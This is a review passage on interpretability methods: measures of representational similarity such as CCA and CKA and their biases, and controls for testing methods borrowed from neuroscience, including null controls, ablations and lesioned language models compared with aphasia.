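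Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA found in the first layer, scaled to length 1, and $z_j$ is the column of activations for unit $j$. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the units' activity. If CCA returns correlations of 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.525. If the first two directions account for most of the activity and the weights are 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, the projection-weighted score is 0.87.

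Morcos, Raghu and Bengio used this score to compare networks that generalize with networks that memorize. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with random labels. The early layers were equally similar in both groups. In later layers, the generalizing networks were more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. Two memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than to a generalizing network, even though all five memorizing networks had learned the same random labels.

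They also found that wider networks converged on more similar representations and had higher test accuracy. Across these networks, accuracy and CCA distance correlated at −0.96, so they suggested that similarity measured on training data might predict performance on new data.

This probably doesn't hold in general. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, varied the noise in the training data and the number of examples, and measured alignment by whether inputs that were close together in one network were also close together in another. Less noise always increased alignment, but more data did not always do so, because alignment was lowest near the point where the network could only just fit all its training examples. They showed mathematically for a simple linear network, and experimentally for others, that alignment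 can increase without generalization improving. The 2018 correlation came from varying width, and similarity may be a useful predictor only in comparisons of that kind.

### The objection to CCA

CCA gives the same result if one representation undergoes any invertible linear transformation, which can rotate the space, stretch some directions and shrink others. This invariance is desirable because, if a matrix $A$ transforms a layer's activations, replacing the next layer's weights $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ undoes the change and keeps the network's output the same.

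Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that this property has a high price. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure with this property generally can't tell one representation from another. Take three images and three units, with these activations in two networks:

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
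| Cat | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 0.1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0.1) |

In the first network the cat is close to the dog, and in the second it is close to the car. But both tables are invertible matrices, so multiplying the first by $A = X^{-1}Y$ produces the second. Any measure unaffected by this multiplication therefore scores the two tables as identical.

Convolutional networks often have layers with more units than there are training images. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio avoided this by averaging each feature map over all positions in the image, which left far fewer columns. But Kornblith and colleagues also object that CCA discards how much activity varies along each direction. They argue that this variation carries information, since networks trained from different random starting weights have similar large principal components. In their view, a measure should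 be invariant only to rotation and overall scaling.

Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), starts as RSA does, with a matrix of similarities between inputs. For centered tables, let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, so that $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

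where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The second form shows the relation to CCA. Both add up the overlaps between directions in the two tables, but CKA weights each overlap by the variance of the two directions.

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth.

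| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, plain average | 1.4% |
| SVCCA, plain average | 9.9% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA | 99.3% |

The networks had ten layers, so guessing would be right about one time in ten. But the result depends on the type of network. In Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, every measure did reasonably well, and a version of CCA was among the best.

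CKA also helped find problems. In a network made eight times deeper than the original, it showed that more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. Linear probes confirmed that these layers added nothing, since accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### CKA's own bias

CKA has a weakness of its own when there are few inputs and many units. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the score that two unrelated random tables will get. If both have $N$ rows and $P$ columns, it simplifies to

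$$\text{CKA}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}$$

With 1,000 images, this score is 0.09 for 100 units, 0.50 for 1,000 units and 0.91 for 10,000 units. It rises because of the diagonal of the similarity matrices, where each image is compared with itself. These diagonal entries are large in any representation, and they dominate the score when units greatly outnumber images. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this.

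The bias is usually large for brain recordings. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 images, then shuffled the scans so that each one was paired with the wrong image. Ordinary CKA hardly fell for the scans, and it didn't fall at all for magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields from brain activity. Debiased CKA was close to zero for the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it showed a small similarity for the scans and none for the magnetic recordings.

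Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA, including the debiased one, is free of bias when an experiment samples only some of the possible inputs and some of the neurons, as every brain recording does. The squared distance between the two similarity matrices, without CKA's normalization, does have an unbiased estimator. Its error shrinks as inputs and neurons are added, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. However, this distance also changes if one system's activity is stronger overall.

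### When variance is a poor guide

PCA, projection-weighted CCA and CKA all give more weight to directions with more variance, which can be misleading. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network learned to report both perfectly, even on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

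The first principal components of that layer separate the inputs clearly by the easy feature and barely reflect the hard one. A researcher using PCA could conclude that the network computes only the easy feature. Regression has a similar problem, because a model can predict much of the variance in a brain area while missing something the area computes. Under RSA, the network looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones.

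Suppose two networks share both the easy and the hard feature exactly, and each feature lies along a single direction. CKA weights each shared direction by the product of its variances in the two networks, which is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for the easy feature and $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ for the hard one. The hard feature then counts for a hundredth as much, although both networks compute it perfectly. CCA would weight the two features equally, but it would also give the same weight to directions of pure noise. Choosing between the measures therefore requires deciding in advance whether variance indicates importance.

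Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear feature can also have several internal representations that no linear transformation converts into each other, so networks that compute the same thing may still look different. The researchers suggest that shared easy features might explain why networks with very different designs match brain recordings about equally well.

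Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that similar representations can lead to different outputs, and different representations to the same output. They recommend comparing outputs as well.

### Do models converge?

These problems matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a prominent claim about modern AI models. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. Part of their evidence was that CKA between vision and language models rises as the language models become more capable.

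Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models would get higher similarity scores even if their representations did not converge. Larger models are wider, which raises CKA through the bias described above. They are also deeper, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

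Their correction is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that images no longer go with their own captions, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many repetitions show what scores arise by chance. If $\tau$ is the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, and 0 if $\tau$ is 0.6 or higher.

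Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. They conclude that the apparent global convergence had largely disappeared. A correlation of 0.45 is still some trend, but a much weaker one than the original evidence suggested.

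Mutual nearest neighbours is a different kind of measure. For each input, it takes the ten closest inputs in one model and counts how many are also among the ten closest in the other. The overlap expected by chance is only $10/1{,}023$, or about 1%, however wide the models are. The measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration, and sufficiently large video models showed the same pattern. But a version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment. As models become more capable, they share more nearest neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours don't align.

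Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is compatible with the Platonic one, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. But shuffling can't show which features the models share. High-variance features largely determine which inputs are close together, so the remaining agreement could mostly involve features that are easy to learn.

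## Testing whether a borrowed method works

Nobody fully knows how a brain or a large trained network works, so researchers who apply a method to either one can't check the results against a known answer. They can instead try the method on a machine that people designed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s. They simulated each of its transistors while it ran three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*), and treated each game as a behaviour.

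Jonas and Kording disabled one of the chip's transistors at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Many of these lesions changed nothing and many stopped all three games, but some stopped only one. A neuroscientist interpreting these results as if they came from a brain might call the transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". But each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that circuit. The label is therefore wrong even though the lesion result is correct, and a different set of games would probably produce different labels. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity was strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their role in the chip had no direct connection with brightness.

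### Artificial networks as a test bed

A microprocessor is a harsh test, because engineers designed it and its parts don't much resemble neurons. Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that trained networks are a better test. This argument develops the review's brief suggestion that researchers could try new techniques on artificial networks first. For this purpose, an artificial network only has to satisfy the method's assumptions and doesn't have to work like a brain. Similarly, the same analysis might suit two animals that do a task in different ways.

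Lindsay proposes grading each method by what it leads to. A method gets the lowest grade if nobody can interpret its result, and the second-lowest if the result offers some intuition but suggests no experiment. It gets the third grade if the result suggests a specific experiment, and the top grade if that experiment then comes out as predicted.

One example is a network that classifies handwritten digits with various kinds of noise added. Demixed PCA, a variant of PCA, looks for directions of activity that each reflect one property of the input, here the digit or the type of noise. If it finds separate directions for the noise, the researcher can remove them and see whether the network classifies digits better. A careful experiment would compare this with removing the same number of random directions, to check whether any improvement depends on the directions the method found.

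Some tools don't suit this kind of testing. Neuroscientists study how random variation is shared between neurons, but most artificial networks have no such variation, so the result would depend on how the researcher added it. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every outcome, so that failed analyses don't go unreported.

Developers usually test a method on data where they already know the answer. Nobody knows the answer for a trained network, which Lindsay considers an advantage because researchers who know what they should find may steer towards it. This seems right, but it relies heavily on an experiment to confirm the explanation, and two different explanations can predict the same outcome.

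### From a weak claim to a testable one

Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Leavitt and Morcos make much the same complaint about interpretability research in their paper on falsifiability. They think it relies too heavily on intuition, and that attractive pictures make this worse.

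Their main example, apart from single units, is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods for making these maps. Many produced nearly identical maps after the researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People find edges informative, so the maps looked sensible even if they were unrelated to the decision. In another experiment, saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images.

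Leavitt and Morcos ask for hypotheses that a specific experiment could prove wrong, preferably about what causes what, with a stated alternative and a baseline. They also want numbers in place of hand-picked examples, and tests on people if a method is supposed to help people. They show what they mean by improving one claim in steps:

| Version | Claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function. | "Foundation" is too vague to test. |
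| Weak | If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. | Selective neurons could exist without mattering. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. | It names no rival explanation. |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on images with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, ablating a curve direction that spans many neurons should do more damage. | |

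The 2018 ablation experiments by Morcos and colleagues tested something close to the third version. The fourth version predicts *which* images the network should classify less accurately, a detail that overall accuracy can hide. It also predicts what should happen if single neurons are the wrong thing to study.

Leavitt and Morcos write that the strong version separates what is necessary from what is sufficient, but both of its experiments are ablations of a trained network, which can't test sufficiency.

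Interpretability has since moved towards interventions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judge that causal methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. But changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour. Lee, Liu and colleagues cite a feature that controlled a model's refusals in chat-formatted text but not in ordinary web text.

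Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no sentence like those in the training data can show which. The difference matters because the model would be inferring gender from profession only if the neuron represents "doctor". Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none meets all three standards. The ratings are their own judgement, so they are more useful as a list of problems than as a measurement.

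### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity at some points in its brain was significantly related to the task. The analysis had not corrected for the number of points tested. A scan covers thousands of points, and if 10,000 of them each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 500 will pass.

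*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) applies the same test to artificial networks. It cites the review by Barrett and colleagues as an example of the analogy often drawn between interpretability and neuroscience. A "dead salmon" here is an explanation that a method gives for a system known to lack the mechanism in question.

The demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Without a correction for the number of tests, many correlations were significant. A linear probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The usual correction would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still gives different words different activations,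 so a probe can probably learn from them that certain words go with bad reviews, even though the network did nothing to work out the sentiment.

The proposed remedy is a null control. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the real network and on $B$ randomized copies, then calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can take little compute. With 100 copies, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

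This means that a good probe score in the other layers is no evidence that training put information about parts of speech there, although those layers may still contain it. The choice of control also changes what the comparison tests. To test whether a small language model encodes the locations of places, researchers randomized the later layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that the model starts from. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Most of what a probe could read from this model's final layers was therefore already available in the embeddings.

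### When several explanations fit

Null controls can't help if two explanations of a real mechanism fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Silencing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still works. A researcher looking for a part of the network that can do the job alone will find that both $A$ and $B$ qualify. The two explanations are also equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help choose between them.

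Forcing a unit *on* does settle it:

| Experiment | Real output | Predicted by "only A" | Predicted by "only B" | Predicted by "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 1$, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 0$, $A$ set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, $B$ set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both units remains. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the possible observations single out one answer, and the extra experiments make this question identifiable. But the authors knew which experiments to run because they had built the network. In a large model, where backup pathways may be active only in some contexts, finding the right experiments is an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the authors recommend reporting all the explanations that fit. This is sensible but may be impractical if there are thousands.

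### Passing the controls is not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) measures how often a test accepts something it should reject. In one experiment on Pythia, a family of small language models, the authors fitted a linear map from one set of activations to another. They accepted the map if either CKA or the share of variance it explained on new data exceeded 0.5. They then tried 20 deliberately wrong maps, including the fitted map followed by a random rotation, and the test accepted 12 of them.

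This happened because CKA compares two sets of activations and ignores the map, so rotating the map can't change the CKA score. The explained-variance score fell to about −0.96 after the rotation, so requiring both scores to pass would have rejected those maps. The result is a reason not to use CKA as evidence for a particular correspondence, but it doesn't show that similarity scores fail in general.

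As an alternative, the authors changed the activations in the first model, used the map to translate the change into the second, and checked whether the outputs of both models shifted in the same way. This intervention rejected all 20 wrong maps and accepted the correct one in all four settings.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and labelled each feature with the word it was most associated with. They accepted a feature if that word was more than four times as common among its activations as in general. All 16 fake features failed this test. They then ablated accepted features to see whether the model got worse at predicting the associated word in particular. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity but other labels. The labels clearly carried information, but more than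 half the features did not show the effect their label suggested.

To check whether the ablation test was too insensitive, the authors ran it on directions that ought to affect a given word by construction. In the two smaller-model settings, ablation detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the labelled features. If labelled features are as easy to detect as the constructed directions, the true share would be about $0.40/0.90 \approx 44\%$, so insensitivity explains little of the shortfall. In the other two settings the check failed, so a negative result there is hard to interpret.

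The result also depends on the type of intervention. When features were switched on where they were normally inactive, 65% passed the test, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Redundancy, as in the two-unit example, could explain the difference.

### Lesioned language models and aphasia

Aphasia is an impairment of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out grammar but understand relatively well, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with disturbed meaning. For over a century, neurologists have used such cases to infer what different brain areas do. In 2026, several groups damaged language models and compared the models' errors with patients' errors.

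Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, used two related models, one of which divides each layer into 64 "experts" and uses eight at a time. They trained copies of the models on transcripts from people with aphasia (313 samples of Broca's and 63 of Wernicke's) and ranked the components by how much they contributed to that training. They then disabled up to 2% of the components in the original models and gave them the text-based parts of a standard clinical test. Disabling the top-ranked components lowered the score more than disabling the same share at random.

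This shows that the ranking found important components, but not that they are specific to a type of aphasia, because components that matter for language in general would probably rank highly too. A useful control would rank components the same way using ordinary speech. The undamaged models also scored only 93.97 to 94.82 on a scale where anything below 93.8 counts as aphasia, so even slight damage could produce a "diagnosis". The evidence that the two kinds of lesion produce different kinds of language is mostly a few sample replies.

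Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to connect a language model's errors to brain damage. Of the 410 stroke patients in their database, 214 had enough data to analyse on picture naming and 184 on sentence completion. They fitted regressions to predict the damage in each of 24 brain regions from a patient's mix of errors, such as wrong meanings or wrong sounds. In patients left out of the fitting, the picture-naming regressions explained at most 26% of the variance in damage in any region.

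They then added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a model with 13 billion parameters, gave it the same tests, and used the regressions to predict a brain lesion from its errors. For each of about 2,000 versions of the damage per test, they found the five patients with the most similar errors and compared their average lesion with the prediction. The prediction matched their average lesion better than that of five random patients in 67% of cases for naming and 68% for sentence completion. The improvement was small, with median rises in correlation of 0.073 and 0.081, respectively.

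Both sides of this comparison start from the same mix of errors. The regression predicts a lesion from the errors, and the matching step looks up the lesions of patients who make those errors. If the regression works for patients at all, the two results should agree to some extent for any humanlike mix of errors, even an invented one. The comparison doesn't use the location of the damage in the model. Invented error profiles put through the same steps would be a better control than random patients, which don't address this problem. Fridriksson and colleagues also say that a match does not imply the same mechanism. For example, they suspect that a heavily damaged model often gives no answer because text generation has collapsed, whereas patients often fail to retrieve a word while still trying to do the task.

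Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set a stricter test by comparing whole patterns of symptoms. They set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component of one layer to zero, in five models with about a billion parameters each. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked 112,426 outputs for a list of clinical symptoms. It did the same for 6,000 texts from a research archive, 5,000 by people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 by people without it. Every symptom appeared in the damaged models, but at very different rates:

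| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Failure to find words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set that clinicians scored by hand, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classic aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues could find lesions that looked more like one type of aphasia than another when they searched for them, which may explain Wang and colleagues' result.

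Their own findings depend partly on the setup. The models always output the most likely next word, which encourages repetition loops, and the rates of individual symptoms varied with the model used to score them. But a difference between lesions to attention and feed-forward components, the two main kinds, persisted under several checks, including replacing weights with their averages instead of zero.

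Similar errors are weak evidence of similar mechanisms because many kinds of damage can produce the same wrong word, so different errors are more informative. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia syndromes depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and are not an inevitable result of disrupting any language system. Their models show that a system can lose language without showing those syndromes, although zeroing random weights is a very different injury from a stroke.

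### The case for continued exchange

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), including Lindsay, argue that interpretability can still learn a lot from neuroscience, particularly how to match a method to a question. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level describes what a system does, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a cash register's computation is addition, its algorithm might be to add in decimal and carry digits from column to column, and its implementation might be gears or silicon.

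Zhonghao He and colleagues think interpretability research has focused on implementation and neglected the computational level. To study deception in a language model, for example, researchers can look for the circuit responsible, but they also need to define what lying would mean for such a system. He and colleagues argue that findings at one level limit what can be true at the others, so a contradiction between levels suggests that something needs more work. Researchers can therefore check a borrowed method without knowing the right answer in advance.

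The framework doesn't establish whether a particular result is correct, but it helps locate some of the mistakes above. "Donkey Kong transistor" uses the name of a whole program for a part that carries out one small step of it. The aphasia studies measure the language that damaged systems produce, and any conclusion about shared mechanisms also requires an account at the algorithmic level, which those comparisons mostly leave out. A researcher could propose the missing steps, for instance that a model selects a word's meaning before its spelling, and then intervene between them to see if the predicted errors appear.
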